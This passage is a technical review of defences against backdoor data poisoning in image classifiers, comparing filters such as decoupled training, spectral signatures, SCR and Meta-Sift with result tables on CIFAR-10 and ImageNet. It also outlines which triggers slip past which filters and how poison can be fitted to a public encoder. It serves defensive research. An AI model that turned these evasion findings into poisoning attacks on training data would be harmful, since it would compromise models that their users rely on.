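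Huang, Li and colleagues plotted image features for two attacks on CIFAR-10, one dirty-label and one clean-label. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster in both attacks. After label-free training, they lay close to images of the same true class. In dirty-label attacks, a poisoned image therefore lies among images whose labels differ from its own, a mismatch that isn't visible in a backdoored model's features.

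The complete method, usually called decoupled training, has three stages:

1. Train the encoder on all the images without labels, for 100 passes through the data.
2. Freeze the encoder and train only the last layer on all the images with their labels. The half of the dataset with the lowest loss becomes the trusted half.
3. Remove the labels from the other half and train the whole network on both. For images without labels, the network learns from its own guesses. The method chooses the trusted half again after every pass.

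In the second stage, the method uses a loss designed for data with wrong labels, which increases the gap between poisoned and clean images. The trusted half needs to contain very little poison, but it can leave out many clean images because the third stage still uses the excluded images without their labels.

On CIFAR-10, decoupled training's trusted half contained 8 of the 2,500 poisoned images when the trigger was a small patch, 38 of 2,500 when it was a warp, and 13 of 1,250 in the clean-label attack. Spectral signatures left between 1,115 and 2,400 poisoned images in the same attacks, even when set to delete 15,000 images. The comparison somewhat favours decoupled training, because its trusted half has only 25,000 images, while spectral signatures kept 35,000.

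Four attacks that had succeeded at least 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 succeeded at most 1.7% of the time against the final model after decoupled training, and accuracy fell by about two to five percentage points. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, no attack succeeded more than 0.33% of the time. The method also worked on photographs of faces labelled by identity, where a label check would depend on whether the outside model could recognise the people.

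The label-free encoder was essential to stopping the attacks. When Huang, Li and colleagues replaced it with one trained in the ordinary way and kept everything else the same, the attacks succeeded at least 98.4% of the time. With the label-free encoder and an ordinary last layer trained on all the labels, attack success rates were between 5% and 12%, but accuracy was only about 82%. The third stage recovered most of the lost accuracy.

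Clean-label attacks need a separate explanation, because the poisoned images labeled as birds do show birds. Huang, Li and colleagues tested the attack by Turner and colleagues, which also distorts each bird. They suggest that these distortions make the poisoned birds resemble various other classes to the encoder, which scatters them. If so, the result may not hold for clean-label attacks that don't distort the images.

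They also tried a trigger designed to make the poisoned images cluster together even in features learned without labels. The trigger could alter every pixel, and it succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defence but only 1.0% of the time after decoupled training. The attackers had designed it using their own encoder, and the clustering probably did not transfer to the defender's encoder, which had started training from different random weights.

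Decoupled training is slow. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that its three stages take about 4, 0.6 and 2 times as long as ordinary training, or 6.6 times in total. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* measured a much larger difference, about seven and a half hours compared with 17 minutes for ordinary training. Using CLIP is faster than decoupled training only because someone else has already trained it. Decoupled training also failed to stop some of the attacks in the same tests.

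## Triggers that a clean extractor ignores or fails to separate

An extractor that never trained on the attacker's labels can still miss poison for three reasons. It may compute the same features whether or not the trigger is present. Its features may respond to the trigger but still leave the poisoned images mixed in with the clean ones. Or the attacker may have designed the poison against that particular extractor. Defenders often describe all three as "the features did not separate", but changing the filter can help only with the last two.

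### The most that any filter can achieve

Suppose a filter uses only an image's features and its label. Let P be the distribution of these quantities among poisoned images and Q their distribution among clean ones. Whatever its statistics, the filter amounts to a region A of possible values, and it flags the images that fall inside. Its true positive rate is then P(A) and its false positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any region can produce:

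TV(P, Q) = the maximum of P(A) − Q(A) over all regions A

It follows at once that, for every filter of this kind,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, it is 0.38. In that case, a filter that caught 95% of the poison would have to flag at least 57% of the clean images.

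Pan and colleagues cite an equivalent result, Le Cam's bound, for the images themselves. The distance between images is 1 as long as the trigger never occurs naturally, so a perfect detector exists in principle. Computing features can shrink the distance but never increase it, because every region of feature values corresponds to some region of images.

The bound is informative only within one class. All 250 poisoned images are labeled "bird", as are a tenth of the clean images. A filter could therefore achieve excellent-looking rates, with 100% true positives and 10% false positives, just by deleting every image with that label.

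An extractor that ignores the grey pixel completely gives a triggered aeroplane the features of an ordinary aeroplane. In a dirty-label attack, that aeroplane is labelled "bird" alongside clean images that have the features of birds, so the distance within the class is the distance between aeroplanes and birds. If some cut puts 95% of each on the correct side, the distance is at least 0.9, and ignoring the trigger has not harmed the filter.

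In a clean-label attack, the attacker might add the pixel to randomly chosen birds. Their features and labels then have the same distribution as those of the other birds, so the distance between the two distributions is 0. A filter that catches 30% of the poison will, on average, also flag 30% of the clean birds. No scoring rule or cut-off can do better than deleting birds at random.

In real clean-label attacks, a clean extractor can usually separate poisoned images from clean ones at least slightly. Turner and colleagues' attack distorts the birds as well as adding a trigger, and an extractor that ignores the trigger may still respond to the distortion. An attacker who picks unusual birds to poison also gives the extractor a difference to detect.

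A large distance does not guarantee success. The best region depends on P, which the defender does not know. Raw pixels have a distance of 1, and spectral signatures failed on them.

### How training can remove a trigger from the features

Label-free methods such as SimCLR train an encoder to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same picture. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse this kind of training with a model in which two sets of hidden variables determine each image:

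x = f(c, s)

The content c is whatever the distortions never change, and the style s is whatever they may change. An image is f(c, s), and its distorted version is f(c, s′), with the same content and at least partly new style. The function f is assumed to be smooth and invertible, so different combinations of content and style never produce the same image. Under this and some further conditions, an encoder trained to give both versions matching features, while keeping its features well spread out, recovers the content and discards the style. This holds even when content influences style, as when aeroplanes tend to have blue backgrounds.

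The distortions used in training determine what counts as "style". If they include random colour changes, a slight tint is style. If they include blurring, so is a fine-grained pattern, and if they include cropping, so is a mark near the edge. A trigger that survives every distortion counts as content, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. Actual training only approximates the theorem. For example, a crop often leaves the corner of a picture in place.

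Pan and colleagues' tests on self-supervised encoders fit this account, although those encoders had trained on the poisoned images. Two of the triggers, a checkerboard patch and a coloured square, hardly worked as backdoors. Activation clustering caught 7% and 10% of that poison, more than any other existing filter tested. The third trigger, designed for self-supervised training, altered the image's frequencies. It worked much better as a backdoor and was easier to find. Activation clustering caught 37% of the poison and Beatrix caught 73%, but spectral signatures still caught only 1%.

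Public encoders differ greatly in what they discard. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of them without retraining any. They processed images in ways people often cannot see, then trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the encoder's features alone. They used six JPEG compression settings, three sharpening settings and three resizing settings, so guessing would be right 17%, 33% and 33% of the time. On ImageNet, the classifier could exceed 80% accuracy on all three using features from models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP. Its accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders.

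Ramos and colleagues suspected that the heavy distortions in self-supervised training were the cause. They trained a captioned-image model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring, and found that these distortions greatly reduced the traces of processing. They are not the whole explanation, though, because SigLIP, another captioned-image model, encodes less about JPEG compression than similar models even though it was trained without them.

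CLIP may therefore ignore a small patch, as Xu and colleagues expect, but respond to a faint change across the whole image. Such responses can affect which images count as neighbours, which many outlier searches measure. For one version of CLIP, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for one ordinary image classifier.

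This is only evidence by analogy, because Ramos and colleagues planted no triggers. They also trained their linear classifier on images labelled with how they had been processed. A defender has no such labels for poison, so an outlier search might still miss a trigger that this kind of classifier could recognise.

### When it matters that the extractor ignores the trigger

Suppose the defender deploys a classifier g that works on the frozen features h of the inspecting model. If adding the trigger to x gives an image x′ with the same features, then

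g(h(x′)) = g(h(x))

The classifier cannot detect the trigger, so poisoned images that the filter missed cannot create a backdoor. The trigger cannot change the classifier's output, and the attack succeeds only on images that the classifier would have assigned to the target class anyway.

Huang, Li and colleagues came close to this when they kept their label-free encoder frozen, and attacks still succeeded 5% to 12% of the time. Ordinary errors, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would account for only about 2%, so the poison evidently still had some effect, either through the wrong labels or through a weak response to the trigger.

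Freezing the features lowers accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10 reached 71% to 73% when only its last layer was trained and 91% to 92% when every layer was. Defenders therefore have a good reason to train the whole final model, but it can then learn from the pixels what the inspecting model ignored. Any clean-label poison that remains in the data can install the backdoor again.

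Decoupled training runs this risk in its last stage. Its trusted half consists of images whose labels fit the features of an encoder trained without labels. If the encoder ignores the trigger, a bird image that contains the trigger and is labelled "bird" fits well and can enter the trusted half. The method then trains every layer on that image with its label. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* explains the weakness of such defences similarly, arguing that relying less on labels does not keep the backdoor out when the labels are correct.

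The table compares CIFAR-10 attack success rates after decoupled training in that 2025 paper with those Huang, Li and colleagues reported in 2022.

| Attack | Labels of the poison | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Wrong | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Warped image | Wrong | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Blended image (Blend) | Wrong | 1.7% | 100% |
| Reduced colours | Wrong | not tested | 99.9% |
| Distorted birds with a patch (LC) | Correct | at most 0.3% | 98.3% |
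| Wave pattern (SIG) | Correct | not tested | 97.5% |
| Altered frequencies | Correct | not tested | 57.8% |

The failures against clean-label attacks would be expected if the encoder ignored the triggers. The failures against the blended image and the reduced colours need another explanation, because ignoring those triggers would have exposed the wrong labels. Perhaps the encoder learned these two triggers. Both cover the whole image, so they survive cropping, and if the encoder treats a trigger as content, it could group the poisoned images together even without labels. But the warp also covers the whole image, and decoupled training stopped that attack.

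It is also unclear why the two papers disagree so sharply about LC and Blend. The clean-label attacks poisoned half of the target class in 2025 and a quarter in 2022, but Blend poisoned 5% of the dataset both times, so the poisoning rate can't explain the disagreement over Blend. The strength of the triggers and the implementation of the defence may have differed. In 2022, very little of the LC poison reached the trusted half, so the encoder's features did separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* reports only the final success rates, so we can't tell whether poison got into the trusted half or a later step went wrong.

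### A trigger that the encoder records but the filters miss

*Secure Transfer Learning* tested an encoder trained without labels on STL-10, a collection of photographs similar to CIFAR-10. It froze the encoder and trained only a three-layer classifier on top of it, using CIFAR-10 data in which a fifth of the target class was poisoned. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with a small patch as the trigger and 89% with a blended image, which shows that the frozen encoder responded to both triggers.

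The classifier's only input was the encoder's output, so the trigger must have changed that output. The classifier is a test on the features, and it gives the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered images but presumably to only a few per cent of the same images without the trigger. By the bound, the total variation distance between the features of triggered and ordinary aeroplanes must therefore be large. But a filter has to distinguish triggered aeroplanes from clean birds, which is a different problem.

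The filters did poorly at that. Confusion training and ASSET, which alter training to expose the poison, each had 1,000 clean images.

| Filter | Patch: true positives | Patch: false positives | Patch: attack success after filtering | Blend: true positives | Blend: false positives | Blend: attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 72% | 6% | 76% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
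| Spectral signatures | 50% | 37% | 59% | 64% | 37% | 39% |
| SPECTRE | 22% | 38% | 75% | 29% | 38% | 69% |
| Confusion training | 0% | none flagged | 92% | 0% | none flagged | 89% |
| ASSET | 32% | 1% | 65% | 23% | 1% | 87% |

At the exact rates, the target class has 6,250 images, 1,250 of them poisoned. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE each delete 1,875 images from every class. A random 1,875 images from the target class would include about 375 poisoned ones. Spectral signatures found 622 with the patch and 806 with the blended image, so the features it used carried some information about the poison. SPECTRE found 277 and 368, no better than chance.

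Activation clustering had the best single result, catching 72% of the patched images, but it missed about 350, and the attack kept most of its strength. The method's 6% false positive rate is calculated over the whole dataset, so if most of the wrongly flagged images came from the target class, that class would have lost about half of its clean images.

Part of the reason lies in what the trainable layers can do. *Secure Transfer Learning* describes the features that the filters read as a linear transformation of the frozen encoder's output. Call that output e(x) and the transformation W. If a filter measures the new features along some direction a, then

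a · (W e(x)) = (Wᵀa) · e(x)

The right-hand side measures the encoder's output along another direction, so no choice of W can move the two groups further apart, relative to their spread, than they already were along the best direction in e(x). Training the whole network changes e(x) itself and can amplify the response to the trigger layer by layer.

The last layers can also lose some of the separation present in earlier layers, because they have to give birds and triggered aeroplanes the same label. A direction that distinguishes clean birds from poisoned images labelled "bird" doesn't help with training as one that distinguishes birds from trucks does, so it may shrink until natural variation among the images hides it.

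Plots of the features support this explanation. They show a clear boundary between clean and poisoned images after training the whole network, but a blurred boundary or none after training only the classifier on top with the same poisoned data. Only the number of trainable layers differs between the two cases, though a two-dimensional plot is a rough way to judge separation in a space with many more dimensions.

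Confusion training failed for a related reason. It works only if the model loses its ability to recognise clean images, but the frozen encoder's features still make them easy to recognise. After the confusing step, the model still predicted the labels of many clean images, so the poisoned ones did not stand out.

Filters that rely on a model learning poisoned images faster than clean ones also have trouble here. With a frozen encoder, the model learned patched images at about the same speed as clean images, and blended ones more slowly. On traffic signs, none of the 1,960 images whose loss fell fastest (5% of the dataset) contained either trigger. The suspect model's score in CLIP-guided defence relies on the same assumption, so it might not work for a model with a frozen encoder.

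Pan and colleagues ran a similar test with a network trained on ImageNet, changing only its last layer. When the trigger was a blended image, activation clustering caught 0.6% of the poisoned samples, spectral signatures caught 11.6%, and confusion training caught none. The two experiments used different encoders pretrained on different datasets, so the failure is less likely to have come from one unlucky choice of encoder.

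ASSET caught 99% of the blended images in Pan and colleagues' test but 23% in the test in *Secure Transfer Learning*. ASSET normally trains an additional full network as its detector. *Secure Transfer Learning* assumes the user lacks the hardware to do that, which may explain much of the difference.

A defender with more computing power can keep the frozen encoder in the deployed model and train every layer of a separate network to inspect the data. Starting that network from random weights may work better. When Pan and colleagues plotted features for a patch attack, clean and poisoned images overlapped more in a network that started from pretrained weights than in one trained from scratch, even though every layer was trainable in both.

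### Poison fitted to a known extractor

Attackers can also download a public encoder and design poison for it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class, carry the correct label and don't contain the trigger. In a particular public network, however, their features resemble those of triggered images from another class. A classifier built on that network learns to link the trigger with the target class, even though the trigger never appears in its training images.

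In ten tests on pairs of ImageNet classes, the resulting classifiers were 98% accurate on clean images but only 44% accurate on triggered ones. Saha and colleagues then gave the spectral signatures filter an advantage by running it only on the poisoned class, which held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. The filter flagged 135 of these 900 images. Choosing 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images, but the filter caught none in eight of the ten tests, 8 in another and 55 in the remaining one. In most cases, the poisoned images lay closer to the middle of the class than many clean images did, along the direction the filter measured.

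Other filters have since done much better. Pan and colleagues tested the same type of attack on CIFAR-10, where spectral signatures caught 54% of the poison, confusion training 82%, Beatrix 90% and ASSET 96%. The original result therefore shows only that one filter failed on one set of features, not that the poison leaves no trace in those features.

The attack also depends on the features staying as the attacker expects. In a version that targeted an earlier layer, classifiers were 50% accurate on triggered images when only the last layer was retrained and 65% accurate when three layers were retrained from scratch, so the attack was weaker but still worked. Huang, Li and colleagues' failed attempt to design a trigger that defeats decoupled training also suggests this dependence.

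A defender who trains an encoder privately has some protection that a user of CLIP lacks, because the attacker can study CLIP directly but can't guess the private encoder's exact weights, even if they guess its design. However, the attacker's images still influence the private encoder, while they have no influence on a public model that was finished before the attack.

### Using earlier layers or several extractors

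In an ordinary network, each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so the total variation distance can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. A trigger that has vanished from the last layer may still be present in an earlier one, and a filter that reads several layers has access to it.

A filter that reads earlier layers may still miss the poison, because those layers also keep more of the natural variety that can hide it. In *FLARE*'s plots, earlier layers helped with a patch trigger but hardly with a warping one. Reading them seems most promising when the poison was fitted to one particular layer, because images that imitate the right features there may look odd in other layers. *Secure Transfer Learning* instead uses agreement between layers to pick out images that are probably clean.

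Adding extractors cannot reduce the distance either, since the combined features include everything in each set. An attacker would have to hide the poison from all of them at once. The simplest way to combine them is to flag an image if any extractor's filter flags it. If three filters each miss 40% of the poison and their misses are independent, only 6.4% gets past all three. But three filters that each wrongly flag 2% of clean images could together flag nearly 6%.

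A second encoder may not fail independently of the first. Encoders trained with the same crops, colour changes and blurring will tend to ignore the same triggers, so the second adds computation but little information. Ramos and colleagues' results suggest pairing models with different training, such as a self-supervised encoder to recognise the object and a model trained on captioned images to detect faint changes in processing. For clean-label poison, a useful third would be a network trained in full on the suspect data with its labels, because it is the only one of the three whose training directly rewards learning whatever trigger the attacker chose.

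## Starting from a small set of clean examples

A network trained in full on the suspect data and its labels picks up natural differences between birds as well as the trigger, and with most filters the defender has to guess which differences come from an attack. A clean reference set reduces this guesswork. The defender runs a few trusted pictures of birds through the same backdoored network and measures how much their features vary without a trigger. Comparing them with the suspect pictures works even though the network is compromised, because it processes both sets in the same way.

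Confusion training uses trusted images to remove what a network has learned about the ordinary classes. SCR, the filter that Yang and colleagues propose, uses trusted images as a standard of comparison, without changing the network.

### Rebuilding each picture from trusted ones

SCR normally needs 30 trusted images per class. Suppose a suspect image labelled "bird" has the feature vector h, and the trusted birds have the vectors r₁ to r₃₀. SCR looks for the blend of trusted vectors that comes closest to h, by choosing weights a₁ to a₃₀ that minimise

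‖h − (a₁r₁ + … + a₃₀r₃₀)‖² + λ(a₁² + … + a₃₀²)

No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The term with λ discourages the method from relying on a single trusted image. Each suspect image gets its own weights, so SCR can rebuild an ostrich mostly from large birds and a sparrow mostly from small ones. The part that the blend fails to reproduce is called the residual:

residual = h − (a₁r₁ + … + a₃₀r₃₀)

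The blend's value for each feature lies between the lowest and highest values among the trusted birds. If a feature responds strongly to the grey pixel but weakly to all the trusted birds, no blend can match that strong response, so most of the trigger's effect stays in the residual.

A large residual is not suspicious in itself, because a clean picture of an odd bird also has one. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. It assumes that the residuals in each class form two round clouds of equal spread, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown point u, and estimates u from the data. It then takes three steps:

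1. Compare the length of u across all the classes. A class is suspect if its value exceeds the median by more than ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between a class's value and the median.
2. In each suspect class, score every image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u.
3. Rebuild each trusted image from the other 29, score it in the same way, and use these scores to set the cut-off.

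With 30 trusted images and the usual settings, the cut-off is about 2.5 standard deviations above the trusted images' average score. The defender does not need to know the poison rate. SCR can work even when poisoned images outnumber the clean ones in their class, where a filter that treats the majority as normal would mistake the poison for clean data. In one test on CIFAR-100, the target label had 2,500 poisoned images and 500 clean ones, and SCR caught 99.4% of the poison.

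### How well SCR works

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. They tested nine of these on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where the other three had attack success rates below 80%. The table gives average true and false positive rates for SCR and four of the eight filters they compared it with.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
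| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |

Yang and colleagues helped SPECTRE by giving it the target class and the number of poisoned images. SCR caught at least 98.2% of the poison in all 30 settings, while each of the eight other filters caught less than 80% in at least one attack on every dataset. SCR flagged nothing when the researchers ran it on the original, unpoisoned datasets.

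The false positive rates can understate the effect on the target class, because SCR can only flag images in suspect classes. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 2% means roughly 950 clean images were flagged. If all of them came from the target class, that class lost nearly a fifth of its clean images. The same calculation gives more than two-fifths on the other two datasets. Even so, the retrained models' accuracy on the target class was only 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than after deleting exactly the poisoned images.

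Fitting a separate blend for each image turns out to be essential. Yang and colleagues tried subtracting simpler things from each feature vector, with these true positive rates:

| What SCR subtracts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fitted blend | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| The average of all trusted images in the class | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| The average of the five nearest | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
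| The single nearest | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison between classes matters just as much. Without it, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images. The method looks for a direction in which the suspect residuals are shifted, and it will find one even in a clean class. The trusted images aren't used in that search, so they score lower in that direction and the cut-off is too low.

SCR therefore depends on the attack having only one target class, or at most a few. If the trigger makes the model assign each image to the next class in the list, every class contains poison and has a strong shift, so the median is high and no class stands out. Yang and colleagues restrict SCR to attacks with a single target and leave the others to future work. In their main tests, poison always made up at least about 9% of the target class. The 250 aeroplanes among 5,000 birds make up just under 5%,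 which would be a harder case.

Yang and colleagues treat an attack tailored to SCR separately from these twelve. An attacker targeting SCR could try to give the poisoned images features that a blend of clean bird images can reproduce. The attacker could also use a trigger that shifts different images in different directions, so that the residuals have little in common.

### When the clean set is not clean

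Thirty images per class is only 300 images for CIFAR-10, but it is 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. If all the data come from the web or an untrusted vendor, the defender has to draw the reference set from the suspect data, and it may include some poisoned images.

A few poisoned images in a supposedly clean set can stop a defence that relies on it from working. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five such defences, first with a clean set and then with a few poisoned images mixed in.

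| Defence | Bad examples | What the figures measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 in 100 | Poison caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 in 1,000 | Detection of backdoored models (guessing gives 50%) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 in 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | 8 in 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
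| MW-Net | 20 in 100 | Accuracy when training on wrong labels | 91.2% | 81.8% |

The frequency detector looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies. It probably failed because it learns what harmless images look like from the trusted images, and one of those contained the trigger. However, the figure of 3.11% is not very stable. In another test, Zeng and colleagues drew the trusted images at random from data with 5% poison, so each set would have contained about five poisoned images. The detector caught 45% of the poison from the same type of attack, and between 0.2% and 53% for four other triggers.

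Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to some of the trusted images and train the model to ignore it. If the trusted set contains poisoned images, training on them teaches the model to respond to the trigger instead. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, and Zeng and colleagues think this is why it tolerates less poison in the trusted set.

A poisoned reference image would harm SCR in two ways. It could help to rebuild the other poisoned images, which would shrink their residuals, and it would raise the cut-off. If 29 trusted bird images score close to zero and one poisoned image scores as high as the other poisoned images, the formula puts the cut-off about halfway between the clean and poisoned scores.

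### Asking people to check

The obvious way to get clean images is to have people inspect them. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and altered 100 examples per set, using a different attack for each set. Three inspectors viewed each set and judged whether each image, shown with its label, was clean.

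The inspectors missed about 8% of the images that only had a wrong label and 11% of the dirty-label backdoor images. When the attack changed the image but not the label, they missed over 86%, compared with the 90% they would have missed by discarding a tenth of the images at random. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

Even for dirty-label attacks, the inspectors are not accurate enough. They would approve about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, so 1.3% of the approved set would be poison. Smaller shares disabled the frequency detector and I-BAU. People might do better with images larger than CIFAR-10's, but Zeng and colleagues tested no other dataset.

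### Why it is easier to find some clean examples than all the poison

A filter has to classify every image, including those in the region where clean and poisoned images overlap, but a defender who needs only 100 clean images of birds can choose them from far outside that region.

If the scores of 5,000 bird images and 250 poisoned aeroplane images follow two bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart, the score is almost useless as a filter. But a defender who uses the same score to pick the 100 images that look least like poison will select only 0.3 aeroplanes on average, compared with about five in a random selection.

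*Secure Transfer Learning* adds that poison can take many forms, while clean images are more uniform and so easier to describe. For example, a defender may be able to recognise typical images of birds without knowing anything about the trigger.

The bell curves show an easy case, however, because the images at the far end are almost all clean. An attack can put poisoned images there instead. Zeng and colleagues used five existing methods of scoring suspicious examples to select the least suspicious images from each class. One method used the trained model to reconstruct a typical image of the class and chose the images closest to it. In a clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of the dog images, all 100 dog images it chose were poisoned, presumably because the reconstructed image contained the trigger.

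Another method chose the images the network had learned most slowly as its clean examples, on the assumption that networks learn poison quickly. When a fifth of the dataset had random wrong labels, about 90% of the images it chose were mislabelled, because networks learn such images slowly too.

### Searching for a revealing split

Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, divides the dataset into two parts and measures how badly a model trained on one part predicts the other. Cross-validation is similar, but its random folds put poison on both sides. Meta-Sift searches for the split that makes these predictions worst, and a split with all the poison on one side should do that.

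In symbols, let θ(B) be the model that minimises the loss on the part B. The method looks for the B that maximises

the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

where L is the loss on one example. A model trained only on poison would also predict clean images badly, so B must contain at least half of the dataset. This makes B the clean side as long as clean examples are in the majority. B must also contain equally many examples from each class.

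Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to B. A small network calculates this weight from the image's loss. After one ordinary pass through the data, training makes a second pass that alternates between improving the classifier on the images with high weights and adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the images with low weights.

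The defender repeats the procedure five times with different random starts, and each of the five models assigns a weight to a differently cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. The images with the highest average weights in each class form the clean set. With a small patch as the trigger, one run could select at most 1,550 CIFAR-10 images before including a poisoned one, while five runs could select 5,170. Without the distortions, the limit was 280.

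Zeng and colleagues used the method to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under twelve attacks, and none of the selected images was poisoned. The result was the same for traffic signs, photographs of faces and three small subsets of ImageNet. It also held on CIFAR-10 when the poison rate rose to 40% of the target class or of the whole dataset, depending on the attack. At 50%, clean images were no longer in the majority, and 12% to 32% of the selected images were poisoned.

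Meta-Sift reliably finds a clean set of only about 5% of the dataset. That is too little to train a good model, but enough for most defences that need trusted images. The frequency detector caught 88.5% of the poison from a patch attack when it used a set chosen by Meta-Sift, and 89.3% when it used a set known to be clean.

Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on clean data will predict the poison badly. This assumption is safe for an aeroplane labelled "bird". It is less safe for a clean-label attack that adds a grey pixel to ordinary birds, because a clean model would classify those birds correctly and nothing would lead the search to exclude them. But Turner and colleagues found that this attack hardly works, and the clean-label attacks that do work usually alter the picture more.

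Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by adding noise to the poisoned images. The first version of the noise reduced a clean model's average loss on those images from 5.1 to 0.0015. They fitted a second version to models Meta-Sift had already trained, and those models then selected only poisoned images from the target class. But when the defender trained Meta-Sift again on the altered data, it selected no poisoned images with either version. This was a fair test for the patch-trigger attack, which still succeeded about 90% of the time, but not for the clean-label attack, because the noise had cut its success rate from 100% to below 10%.

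*Secure Transfer Learning* got much worse results from Meta-Sift with a frozen encoder, where only the last layers could learn. Meta-Sift selected 1% of each class in CIFAR-10 data poisoned with blended images. When 30% of the target class was poisoned, 68 of the 71 images it selected from that class were poisoned, although at 25% none were.

### Finding seeds in several layers

Trusted Core Bootstrapping, a method from *Secure Transfer Learning*, starts by finding a few clean images, called seeds. It finds them using two rules and features from several layers of the suspect model.

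In each layer, the majority rule groups the images of each class by how densely their features are packed. It keeps only the images that belong to the largest group in every layer. The consistency rule then counts how many of each remaining image's nearest neighbours are from the same class and stay neighbours in every layer. The 1% of each class with the most consistent neighbours become the seeds. A poisoned aeroplane might lie among the birds in the last layer, but it is less likely to have the same birds around it in all the earlier layers.

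The seeds contained no poison in 212 of 225 tests, which covered five datasets and poison rates from 10% to 30% of the target class. Results were slightly worse on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Many of its images show parts of neighbouring digits, so fewer are typical of their class.

### Growing the clean pool

A defender who has a few clean images can train a model on them and use it to find more. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) introduced an early version of this, adaptive splitting, which starts with ten clean images per class. It keeps the dataset in two pools, and the sizes and contents of the pools change throughout training. The model learns from the images in the clean pool with their labels, and from all the others without labels. The clean pool grows in three stages:

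1. At first, it takes in the images with the lowest loss in each class, a few at a time.
2. Once the model is reasonably accurate, it takes the images with the lowest loss in the whole dataset, whatever their class.
3. Finally, it adds clean images that the model still finds difficult. The defender copies the model, trains the copy on the whole dataset for one pass, and selects the images whose loss fell the least.

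The final stage is necessary because a poisoned aeroplane and an unusual bird can both have a high loss. A network learns a trigger quickly, so one pass of ordinary training on a copy of the model reduces the aeroplane's loss much more than the bird's. The defender then discards the copy, since it may have learned the backdoor.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, adaptive splitting reduced the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 1.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.3%. The ten clean images per class can come from a different dataset. In one test, the defender's only clean images were 100 from ImageNet, and the defender trained an initial model on these and the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. None of the four attacks in that test succeeded more than 3.5% of the time.

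Trusted Core Bootstrapping finds its seeds in the suspect data and adds a step before this kind of growth. It runs confusion training with the seeds as the clean images, then adds the images with the highest loss to the pool, rather than removing those with the lowest, and repeats the process. The images with the highest loss are almost all clean, even with a frozen encoder, where confusion training fails as a filter.

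On CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images, the pool contained at most 7 of them across seven attacks when it had grown to 10,000 images, compared with about 250 in a random selection of that size. The advantage shrinks as the pool grows. At 25,000 images, the pool contained 387 poisoned images in the worst case, compared with about 625 in a random half. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, a pool of half the dataset contained 82 of the 125 images with a patch, more than a random half would. The method therefore stops this step when the pool holds a tenth or a fifth of the data, then continues with stages much like those of adaptive splitting.

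Eventually the pool has to stop growing, because a growing share of the images still outside it are poisoned. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a blended image as the trigger.

| Share of the dataset in the pool | Poisoned images in the pool | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 1.6% | 77.1% |
| 80% | 0 | 2.3% | 80.6% |
| 85% | 5 | 3.7% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 13 | 5.9% | 87.4% |
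| 95% | 88 | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| 97% | 568 | 71.5% | 85.5% |

*Secure Transfer Learning* stops growing the pool at 90% of the dataset, but a real defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned or how often the attack succeeds. Accuracy is little help, since it drops by less than one percentage point between 90% and 95%. The right stopping point also depends on the attack. With a wave pattern as the trigger, the attack succeeded only 3.1% of the time even when the pool reached 95% of the dataset.

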